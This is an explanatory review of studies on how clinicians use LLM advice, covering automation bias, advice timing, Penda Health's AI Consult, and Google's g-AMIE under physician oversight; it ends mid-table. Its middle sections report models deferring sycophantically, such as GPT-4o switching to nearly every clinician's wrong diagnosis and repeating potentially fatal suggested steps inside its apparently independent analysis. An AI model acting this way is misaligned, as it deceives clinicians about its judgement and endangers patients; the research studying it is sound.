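*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found much larger effects in radiology. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

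Experience seems to have protected physicians better in a study of skin conditions by Orson Xu and colleagues, published in Nature Medicine in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports that nearly 800 people took part, from laypeople to primary care physicians. When the AI was wrong, its fluent explanations lowered laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, while the physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. According to Xu, this is because experts can test an explanation against what they already know, whereas novices treat it as part of the evidence.

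If that is right, the form of the explanation should matter to experts too. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this with 101 US radiologists and 20 real cases in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They used GPT-4's own mistakes rather than planting errors. One group received no advice. The others received a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The ranges in the table depend on whether the model's explanation was correct. "Followed" means that the radiologist gave the model's diagnosis, or the first one in its list.

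| | Diagnosis only | Five ranked diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first choice) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no advice | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 12.2 points |
| Followed a correct diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The list of five did worst, even though it resembles the way doctors are taught to reason. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options create an illusion of completeness, so the radiologist stops looking for others.

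They attribute the success of step-by-step reasoning to radiologists' ability to check it and override its flaws. The table supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the list, since radiologists who saw a bare diagnosis rejected wrong advice about as often as those who saw the reasoning. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by persuading radiologists to accept correct advice, though the model was wrong on only four of the 20 cases in that format, too few to measure overriding precisely. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from earlier research, in which almost every kind of explanation changed how much weight clinicians gave to AI advice without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

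### Advice before or after the clinician's own assessment

A hospital can also decide when the clinician sees the advice. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared showing it before and after the physician answered. The 70 participants were US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, and each had an hour for up to six vignettes based on real patients. One group pasted each case into a customised version of GPT-4 and saw its analysis before answering. The other answered first using conventional resources, then pasted in the case and their answer, read the model's analysis and decided whether to revise. The software could also show the two assessments side by side, with points of agreement and disagreement and a critique of each diagnosis.

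The marking scheme resembled the Lahore trial's, with 19 points for each case. The first answers from physicians in the second group served as the baseline.

| | Conventional resources | AI after the physician | AI before the physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Gain over baseline (95% confidence interval) | – | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |
| Average time per case | – | 688 seconds | 631 seconds |

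The three-point gap between the two orders could easily be due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect a gap of ten. The difference in time could also be due to chance. However, physicians who saw the advice first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (1.1 to 16) on the four points for the final diagnosis and next steps.

Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and the model alone scored 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures), well above the physicians' 75%. Physicians who deferred to a model that good would usually raise their scores. The trial therefore shows which order makes better use of good advice, but provides little evidence about which order helps physicians reject bad advice. It would be a mistake to conclude from it that hospitals should show the advice first.

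Columbia DBMI reports that in Xu's study, physicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement deferred to it noticeably more, especially when it came with an explanation. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research on older diagnostic software in which early suggestions improved accuracy and late ones hardly helped, perhaps because doctors had already settled on an answer.

Physicians in Everett's second group still seemed open to changing their minds. Fourteen of the 43 asked the model no further questions, but all 14 revised something after reading its analysis. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the case twice, since no group took a second look without AI.

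Having clinicians write down a diagnosis before they see the advice also leaves a record, so a hospital can later count how often the advice changed a right answer to a wrong one. This isn't possible when the advice comes first, because nobody can tell what the clinician would have thought without it.

### How the clinician's answer steers the model

A less obvious problem in the second-opinion group was that the model had the physician's answer from the start, even though the software instructed it to analyse the case independently before considering that answer. Everett and colleagues compared 58 of the model's analyses with physicians' initial answers. The model's analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 3% of the time when it was given only the case, and 48% of the time when it was also given the physician's answer.

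Lopez, Everett and colleagues examined this on a larger scale in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), a preprint first posted in March. They ran 61 published case records from the New England Journal of Medicine through eight models in 21 configurations, with 20 runs for each case and condition. In the first condition, the model received only the case. In the second, it also received sensible next steps and an expert's list of possible diagnoses that included the right one. In the third, the list lacked the right diagnosis, and the next steps were mistakes that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly make. They always instructed the model to do its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician.

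Expert input raised the share of analyses that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and every configuration improved. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that this overstates the gain in reasoning, because a model could score by copying the expert's list. Misleading input lowered the share by 5.4 points on average. The effect ranged from almost nothing for Gemini 3 Pro to a loss of 29.8 points for GPT-4o, the model used in the Lahore trial.

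Models also repeated harmful suggestions. Clinicians had rated the potential harm of 246 of the misleading next steps on a scale from mild harm to death. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal ones in at least one of its 20 runs, and the best configuration of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%. Across all models, an average of 32% of the potentially fatal steps appeared at least once, but only 5% appeared in more than half of the runs.

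Lopez and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary flattery, where a clinician can see that the model is agreeing with them and discount it. Here, the model includes the clinician's suggestion in what looks like its own analysis, and the clinician cannot tell that the model would not have proposed it unprompted.

Misleading input matters because a second opinion is valuable only to the extent that it can differ from the first. Suppose a clinician misses the diagnosis in 20% of cases. In the preprint, GPT-5 without extended reasoning left the correct diagnosis off its list in 24.5% of runs when it worked alone, and in 34.9% after misleading input. If the two judgements were independent, both would miss the diagnosis in 4.9% of cases, rising to 7.0% with misleading input. The true figures are probably higher, since cases the clinician misses are likely to be hard for the model as well.

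Arguing with the model weakens the check further. In another experiment, the model committed to a diagnosis, and a simulated clinician then argued for a different one. The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates, assuming that the clinician and the model disagree, each is equally likely to be right, and the model then switches to the clinician's view.

| Model | Switched when the clinician was right | Switched when the clinician was wrong | Chance that the clinician is right after a switch |
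|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 51% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% | About 80% |
| Qwen3 80B with reasoning | 12% | 7% | 64% |

A clinician learned almost nothing from persuading GPT-4o, because it agreed with nearly everyone who challenged it. Agreement from GPT-5 with reasoning was more informative, but that model also rejected about three quarters of valid corrections. The wrong diagnoses in these tests were plausible and came with supporting arguments. Models generally accepted weaker alternatives less often, though GPT-4o still accepted 79% of the weakest.

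As a simple remedy, Lopez and colleagues added a statement to the input saying that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning. In the three models they tested, this recovered the diagnoses lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps. Running the model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs removed most of the harmful steps and kept 73% of the helpful ones, but required much more computing.

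A hospital could also prevent the steering, instead of correcting for it, by having the software analyse the case from the record alone and hide the result until the clinician has entered an assessment. Neither judgement would then influence the other before the two are compared. This differs from both orders that Everett and colleagues tested, and it would take the clinician longer than reading the advice first. If the clinician then discusses the comparison with the model, its answers may again shift toward the clinician's view, so its first analysis is the one worth keeping.

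### Whether the pair beats either alone

Most of the evidence on diagnosis is against hospitals' usual assumption that a clinician with an LLM will do better than either would alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial from which Everett and colleagues took their vignettes and scoring. Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. Everett's customised software raised physicians' scores much more, but not above the model's own score.

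Reviews find the same pattern, in which a clinician with an LLM often beats a clinician without one but does not reliably beat the LLM alone. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. Epocrates describes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which working with AI improved results when the people were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better.

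Some algebra shows why. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the model's advice is right, *f* the share of right advice that clinicians follow, and *r* the share of wrong advice that they replace with the right answer. Then

accuracy of the pair = *a* × *f* + (1 − *a*) × *r*

Clinicians using the model are more accurate than the model alone only if the errors they correct, (1 − *a*) × *r*, outnumber the right answers they reject, *a* × (1 − *f*).

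In Spitzer's step-by-step group, the model was right in 80% of cases and radiologists followed 91% to 94% of its correct diagnoses, so they lost 5 to 7 percentage points of accuracy by rejecting good advice. To make up for the larger loss, they would have had to correct about 37% of the model's errors. They overrode 70% of its wrong diagnoses, but the model alone still outperformed them, so they must have corrected fewer than 37%. At best, about half of those overrides led to the correct diagnosis, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another. Rejecting a wrong diagnosis is therefore not enough to fix the error, as deleting a hallucination from a visit note would be, because the reviewer still has to find the right diagnosis.

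The more accurate the model, the harder it is for clinicians to improve on it. If the advice is right 95% of the time and clinicians follow 95% of the right advice, rejecting the rest lowers accuracy by 4.75 percentage points. The model's errors account for 5 points, so clinicians would have to correct 95% of them to break even. Rejecting less advice would reduce the loss, but clinicians who rarely reject advice will also correct few errors. Epocrates reports that people with the most expertise are the most reluctant to follow algorithms, so the same doctors may reject too much good advice in some cases and accept too much bad advice in others.

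This does not mean that the model should diagnose alone. The formula counts every error equally, but a hospital may reasonably accept slightly more errors overall if fewer of them are catastrophic. The model in these studies also received a tidy account of the case, which in practice a clinician has to obtain by listening, examining and choosing tests. BMJ Digital Health & AI's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that on complex reasoning tasks AI alone can outperform clinicians who use it, but points out that such tasks are only part of clinical practice.

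Researchers have begun to test advice under more realistic conditions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a system that made suggestions during a spoken consultation, while the physician was still gathering information. Physicians using it also showed signs of overreliance.

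## Safety prompts in Nairobi primary care clinics

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses an LLM to check clinicians' work instead of drafting it. The clinician writes the notes, diagnosis and prescription, and Penda's software, AI Consult, warns of possible errors along the way. AI Consult is a form of clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations. A clinician who ignores it gives the care they had already chosen, whereas signing a faulty draft unread would pass on the LLM's error.

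Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, provide most of Penda's care, often without a doctor to consult. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, credits AI Consult with helping her detect a congenital heart defect in an infant who she said "would have just gone home" otherwise.

### How a check works

Five fields of the EHR can trigger a check: the chief complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medication (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). When the clinician finishes typing in one of them and moves on, the EHR sends the record of the visit so far to GPT-4o. The accompanying prompt summarises clinical guidelines, describes Penda's clinics and gives examples of when to use each colour. The model returns a colour, a reason and an action to consider, in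 under three seconds on average.

| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell, which the clinician can open or ignore |
| Red | Safety-critical concerns | A pop-up that the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing |

Only a red warning interrupts the clinician, by showing a pop-up. After acknowledging it, the clinician can leave the entry alone or change it, and a change triggers another check. In one example, a red warning led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

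Penda first tried running checks when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the next steps and were uncomfortable retracting them. An earlier version of AI Consult, which clinicians opened by clicking a button, reached only about 60% of visits.

### The 2025 study

Korom and colleagues studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. The paper gives a total of 39,849, but the visits in its two groups add up to 39,579. Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians at each clinic to receive AI Consult. The analysis compared 57 clinicians who had it with 49 who did not. For the comparison group, the software ran silently and logged the warnings it would have shown.

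A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored the history, investigations, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The table covers visits from March onwards, after clinicians had had a month to get used to the software. The approximate error rates in the last column are calculated from the published reductions.

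| Error | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) | Visits per error avoided | Error rate without and with AI Consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) | 11.3 | 28% and 19% |
| Investigations | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) | 27.8 | 35% and 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) | 18.1 | 35% and 29% |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) | 13.9 | 57% and 49% |

Clinicians with AI Consult made about 5.5 fewer diagnostic errors and 7 fewer treatment errors per 100 visits. About half of their treatment plans still contained an error by the panel's standard.

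The panel saw only the written record, and AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the median note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who asks how long a cough has lasted but doesn't write down the answer may get a low score for history, and a prompt to record it could raise the score without changing the care. Incorrect diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions also became less common, which longer notes explain less well. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly about whether it contained an error.

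OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, has a commercial interest in these results. It funded the study, selected the physician panel and took part in the analysis and reporting, and two of the four corresponding authors work there. In its announcement, OpenAI describes the gap between what models can do and how people use them as the main obstacle to progress, a conclusion that suits a company selling models. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much this interest could have affected the error counts, but they do not protect against choosing a favourable measure.

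### Red warnings left unresolved

Penda tracked how often clinicians acted on red warnings by counting visits "left in red", where the last check in at least one category was still red. At first this happened in 35% to 40% of visits in both groups, so clinicians who could see the warnings were resolving hardly more problems than those who couldn't.

Part of the trouble was that the software had slowed down as more clinicians used it. Some clinicians also wrote their notes late, when the patient might already have collected the medication. Penda made the software faster and coached clinicians to document during the visit. Respected colleagues at each clinic promoted the tool, and managers showed clinicians their own left-in-red rates and how they ranked against their peers.

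The left-in-red rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% in the comparison group. The reduction in diagnostic errors was 6.4% in the first month, which could easily be due to chance, and 16.0% afterwards. Penda improved the software and increased its coaching at about the same time, so the study can't separate their effects. Among the clinicians with the highest left-in-red rates, the rates rose again towards the end.

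A rate of zero would be a poor target, because clinicians are right to dismiss some warnings. The panel found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits whose diagnosis was left in red, so more than half of those diagnoses were acceptable. Clinicians ranked on this measure may also learn to clear warnings just by adding a sentence to the note. A green tick doesn't guarantee good care, since the panel found errors in 21% of diagnoses and 34% of treatment plans that ended in green. For investigations, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour.

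Clinicians needed time to deal with the warnings. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without, a difference that would add about an hour to a day with 20 patients. Patients did not report clearly better results. Penda's follow-up calls reached fewer than four in ten patients. Among those reached, 3.8% in the AI Consult group and 4.3% in the comparison group said they were not feeling better, a difference well within what chance could produce.

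Penda also reviewed 12 safety reports and found none in which AI Consult's advice had actively caused harm. Two concerned patients who died, and AI Consult had generated red warnings for both. One was a young adult with chest pain in the comparison group, whose clinician could not see the warnings. The other was an infant with low oxygen levels in the AI Consult group. Penda could not determine whether the infant's clinician had seen the warnings, because the software was not yet displaying them reliably.

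### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

A larger test of patient outcomes began four days after the first study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) reports a trial that enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or unsuitable prescription.

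Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI Consult group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the comparison group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours AI Consult but could be due to chance. The adjustment reversed the direction of the raw difference, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. For example, one clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI Consult group and 401 to the comparison group, while another contributed 90 and 585.

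The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Some clinicians in the comparison group may also have used AI Consult in the earlier study and remembered what they learned from it, which would narrow the difference between the groups.

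A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 records and gave better ratings to the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes of clinicians who used the tool. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), an announcement from one of the research centres involved, headlines this finding. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the LLM. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time in the first study may not be inevitable.

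The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing AI Consult, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

### Better records and better care

Clinicians in both Penda studies kept better records, but neither study showed that patients did better. The trial may have been too small to detect a difference, since treatment failure was rare. Reviewers may also overestimate how much a better record improves care, and a study in Nigeria supports this explanation.

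*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar workflow at two clinics in Kano. Community health workers examined patients and wrote a care plan, then received LLM feedback and could revise the plan. A physician examined and treated the same patients and later rated both versions without knowing which was which.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said that the feedback had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. The physicians saw little or no improvement. Academic doctors also compared the plans for 59 patients, using only the records, and judged that the share with an error fell by 15.8 percentage points after the LLM's feedback. The physicians who had treated those patients put the fall at 3.6 points, which could easily be due to chance.

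The academic doctors had more training and may have been right to value some changes more highly, particularly for patients with high blood pressure. But they could not know what the health worker had failed to ask or record. The panels in the Penda studies could not know this either, so their error counts are weaker evidence than the blinded design suggests.

Abaluck and colleagues also used GPT-5 to compare the advice with the physicians' own plans. Health workers followed 37% of recommendations that would have brought their plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have moved it further away, so their choices were hardly better than chance. These health workers had trained mainly for community outreach and basic care, so Penda's clinical officers might choose better.

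### Alert fatigue and wrong advice

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore warnings after seeing too many, especially minor or mistaken ones. AI Consult produced about 7.5 responses per visit in the 2025 study, though many were green and didn't interrupt the clinician. Early in testing, acknowledging one red pop-up could trigger another check before the clinician had finished typing, which led to a string of inappropriate warnings. Penda fixed this, relaxed the standard for a complete history and stopped the software from prompting for tests its clinics didn't offer. Some clinicians still complained, including one who reported red warnings for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient was vomiting everything.

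Clinicians in the randomised trial often dismissed good warnings too. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 71.6% of cases, which must include many where the clinician partly followed the advice. These figures don't show how much of the resistance came from fatigue rather than reasonable disagreement or lack of time. Unlike the first study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

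In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024, when clinicians still had to click a button to request advice. Reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and clinicians at least partly adopted them in 67 of those visits (58%). The advice reduced or removed the risk in only 22% of the visits where the clinician's first entry had raised a safety concern.

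This comparison probably exaggerates clinicians' preference for bad advice. When Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the recommendations flagged as major safety concerns, most involved omissions, such as endorsing an unsuitable test or treatment that the clinician had already chosen. Clinicians could follow such advice without changing their plan, as they would have to for a useful correction. The AI's advice also reduced or removed a risk in 118 visits, compared with 67 in which clinicians adopted something harmful, and follow-up reviews found no resulting injuries.

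Some of the software's mistakes involved local shorthand and conditions. It expanded "FGC", which meant "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision", and flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although lower readings are expected at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. A clinician who had just examined the patient could easily spot either mistake. Doctors in the paediatric discharge trial often missed wrongly expanded abbreviations, but those appeared in a longer document they had to approve.

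### How independent the first judgement is

The clinician writes first, so the EHR can preserve their original decision, as in the trials where physicians recorded a diagnosis before seeing AI advice. The clinician also has to think about the case before seeing any advice.

This independence is only partial, because AI Consult checks each field as the clinician completes it. By the time clinicians enter a diagnosis, they may already have seen the LLM's comments on the history and tests. The LLM's judgement isn't independent either, because its input includes the clinician's entry and it may endorse a mistake. AI Consult also depends on what the clinician has recorded. In three of the 12 safety reports, it could not have helped because the necessary details were missing from the record or the patient had left before care was complete.

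Clinicians could also become less careful if they expect the software to catch their mistakes. Robert Korom told Time after the first study that "we probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this". Over that study's 11 weeks, the share of visits in which the first check in any category was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI Consult, but not in the comparison group. Those with the tool were apparently learning to avoid the warnings, although some of the improvement may have come from writing notes to suit the software. Neither Penda study tested how clinicians performed after losing access to the tool.

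## Physician sign-off on an AI consultation

Clinicians at Penda Health examine the patient, and software checks their work. Google's g-AMIE reverses these roles. The software interviews the patient by text and drafts a diagnosis, a plan and a message to the patient. A physician who has never met the patient later decides whether to send the message. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calls this asynchronous oversight, because the physician and the patient don't have to be available at the same time.

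AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's research system for medical conversations. Its guardrailed version, g-AMIE, must not give patients individual medical advice.

### How g-AMIE separates history from advice

g-AMIE consists of three agents, each an LLM with its own instructions. All three run on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google has since replaced with newer models.

The dialogue agent asks about the patient's complaint, past illnesses, medication and family history, and updates its summary of the case before each reply. Once it has enough information to list possible diagnoses, it asks questions that could help distinguish them. It then shows the patient a summary to correct, invites questions and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.

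The guardrail agent checks each reply for individual medical advice before the patient sees it. Vedadi and colleagues define such advice as a diagnosis drawn from the patient's symptoms, history or results, or a recommendation tailored to the patient, such as a drug, test, referral or lifestyle change. The agent rewrites any reply that contains either, making up to three attempts. The dialogue agent's instructions also forbid advice, but worried patients may press for an answer, and a model trained to be helpful may give one. When one actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE replied that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities.

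The software therefore reasons about diagnoses throughout the interview but doesn't share its conclusions with the patient. It isn't always clear what counts as advice. g-AMIE told one actor that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful, which is arguably a recommendation. Three raters checked 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations for advice and agreed only 80% of the time.

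After the interview, the third agent writes a note in the standard SOAP format: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and test results), assessment (likely diagnoses and the reasons for them) and plan. It writes the parts in that order, then writes the draft message.

The physician reviews the transcript, the note and the message side by side in the "clinician cockpit", a web page that ten outpatient physicians helped design. The physician can edit the note and the message, and must then either send the message or request a follow-up consultation.

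### The simulated trial

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE on 60 invented cases, with actors playing the patients. Half of the cases involved conditions that UK guidance expects physician associates to diagnose or manage independently.

An actor played each case three times, once each for g-AMIE, a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and a primary care physician. The comparison groups were ten nurse practitioners, ten physician assistants and 20 early-career physicians. Like g-AMIE, they interviewed the actors by text, withheld individual advice, and wrote a SOAP note and a message afterwards. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, acted as overseers and reviewed the cases in the cockpit without knowing who or what had conducted the interview. Independent physicians then rated the interviews, the notes and the overseers' decisions, and an LLM scored the diagnoses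 against the correct answers.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Rate of invented or misremembered details | 12.5% | 14.3% | 21% |
| Messages the overseer approved, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Overall quality after review rated poor or worse | 20% | 25% | 35% |

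Raters found no g-AMIE interview that definitely contained individual advice, though only one rater judged each interview. They also considered g-AMIE's notes more complete, accurate and readable than the human groups' notes, and the actors preferred talking to it. Its plans covered only 38.5% of the next steps the case writers had recommended, though still more than the 33% to 34% covered by the human groups.

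### What the overseers changed

The overseers approved 56 of g-AMIE's 60 messages, but independent raters considered the overseer's decision appropriate in only half of the cases. In 43% they thought the message needed different editing, and in 7% they thought there wasn't enough information to decide.

Editing also rarely improved the diagnoses. The published percentages imply that the overseers' edits improved g-AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 4 cases, made it worse in 13 and left its quality unchanged in 43. Edits improved the primary care physicians' lists in 12 cases and those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 10. Some of this difference is expected because a good list has less room to improve. The physicians in the Seoul study also seemed to edit good drafts towards what they would have written themselves.

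The overseers' edits tended to improve g-AMIE's follow-up arrangements, where it was weaker than the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, but to worsen its choice of tests, where it was strong. Vedadi and colleagues also report that overseers consistently corrected invented details. That finding comes from a qualitative reading of the edits, so it is weaker evidence than a measured correction rate, but it suggests that overseers were better at checking facts than at improving the reasoning.

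Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60% of the time that physicians in an earlier study had needed for a complete text consultation, a saving of 40%. The saving would be smaller if patients whose messages the overseer rejects then need a full consultation. If 7% of patients needed one, the average physician time would be 67% of a consultation, a saving of one third. If overseers rejected 40% of the messages, they would save no time. Typing is also a slow way to consult, so the saving over a spoken visit could be smaller.

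Overseers took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's cases than the human groups' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were much longer. They often shortened these notes, for instance by deleting the reasons for the diagnoses. In interviews, they described editing as mentally demanding, partly because the same text had to serve the patient, other clinicians and the billing department.

### Why the comparison groups were at a disadvantage

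The trial doesn't show that g-AMIE is better than clinicians at consultations, because Google built the software for this way of working and the clinicians had no training in it. Stutz and Harris (2025) acknowledge in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* that the trial probably underestimates clinicians' abilities significantly.

The ban on advice was especially awkward for the physicians. Medical schools teach them to form a diagnosis as they ask questions, and in practice they usually tell the patient what they think. One physician in the trial broke the rule by promising to order blood work, as a physician normally would. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants may have been more used to taking a history without discussing its implications. They also had more years of experience, so their better scores don't show that they are better diagnosticians.

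Working by text put both groups at a further disadvantage, because an LLM can quickly produce long, sympathetic replies and a detailed note, while a clinician has to type them. Vedadi and colleagues did not test clinicians who talked to the patient normally and used an LLM to write the note, which is closer to how many of them now work. All the authors worked for Google, and its parent company, Alphabet, funded the study.

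### Reviewing a patient one has never met

An overseer who reads the whole transcript can check g-AMIE's note more thoroughly than most users of ambient scribes can check theirs, because the transcript is on the same screen as the note. In one case, g-AMIE missed pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Comparing the note with the transcript could reveal this kind of error.

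The overseer can't get the answer to a question that g-AMIE never asked. The case writers listed ten warning symptoms for each case, and g-AMIE covered 64% of them on average. This was more than either human group covered, and good clinicians don't ask about every possible symptom. Still, a clinician talking to the patient can ask another question as soon as something seems odd, while the overseer has to request a new consultation, which delays the answer.

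The overseer can't examine the patient or notice that they look pale. The objective part of the note contains only what patients can measure or report themselves, such as a temperature taken at home. Overseers wanted to be able to phone the patient, order a test or call an ambulance. The cockpit offered only two options, so some may have approved messages they would otherwise have held back until they knew more.

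The cockpit also shows g-AMIE's diagnosis before the overseer forms their own. This may encourage deference, as it did among physicians in Xu's study of skin conditions. Hiding the assessment and plan until the overseer has entered a diagnosis could use up much of the time saved.

### AMIE with real patients

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested another version of AMIE at a primary care practice in Boston. Schaekermann (2026), in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, announced the journal version in October. Patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told them their possible diagnoses. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it, and the patient then saw a different clinician as planned. The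 study therefore didn't test remote sign-off, but it shows how AMIE performs with real patients.

Of the 114 patients who began a chat with AMIE, Google's AI chatbot, 100 finished it and 98 also attended their appointment. The supervising physicians never had to stop a chat for any of the preset safety reasons. According to the preprint, they stepped in to clarify or correct something in three chats, including one where AMIE mistook a past operation for a future one. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the journal version gives a figure of up to six.

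AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final one, or something very close, for 88 of the 98 patients (90%). Its leading diagnosis was right for 55 (56%), so an overseer who approved messages naming only that diagnosis would have sent the wrong one to 43 patients. The 56% is well below g-AMIE's 82% with actors. The two figures come from different models and scoring methods, and some of the real patients needed tests before anyone could diagnose them, but the gap is still a reason not to expect the simulated results in a clinic.

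Blinded raters found no clear difference in quality between AMIE's diagnoses and those of the clinicians who saw the patients, but they considered the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had AMIE's transcript and could also read the health record and examine the patient. A remote overseer would have the transcript but could not examine the patient.

In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians said they had no chance to look at the AMIE transcript or its summary before the visit. Research staff had to email these documents, so a system built into the EHR should deliver them more reliably. In 33 of the other 44 surveys, clinicians found AMIE helpful for preparing. An unread transcript did little harm in Boston because the patient had an appointment anyway. With g-AMIE, the patient would either wait for an answer or receive unchecked advice if the physician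 approved the message without reading it.

The Boston study had no comparison group, and it excluded pregnant patients, mental health complaints and anyone who needed emergency care. Live supervision also added physician time to every case. Google has since launched a nationwide randomised study in virtual care with the care provider Included Health, as described in Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. In August 2026, Google still called AMIE a research system.

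### Sorting uses by risk

g-AMIE's overseers review every case, whether the patient has a cold or chest pain. Some services already vary the amount of review. Vedadi and colleagues describe ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India that passes a question to nurse-midwives only when it can't answer it. At the other extreme, a general practitioner must rate every reply by Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, within 15 minutes.

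*Self-regulating the use of large language models in clinical practice* (Mohammad et al., 2026, BMJ Health & Care Informatics) proposes four tiers based on how much harm an error could do.

| Tier | Examples | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
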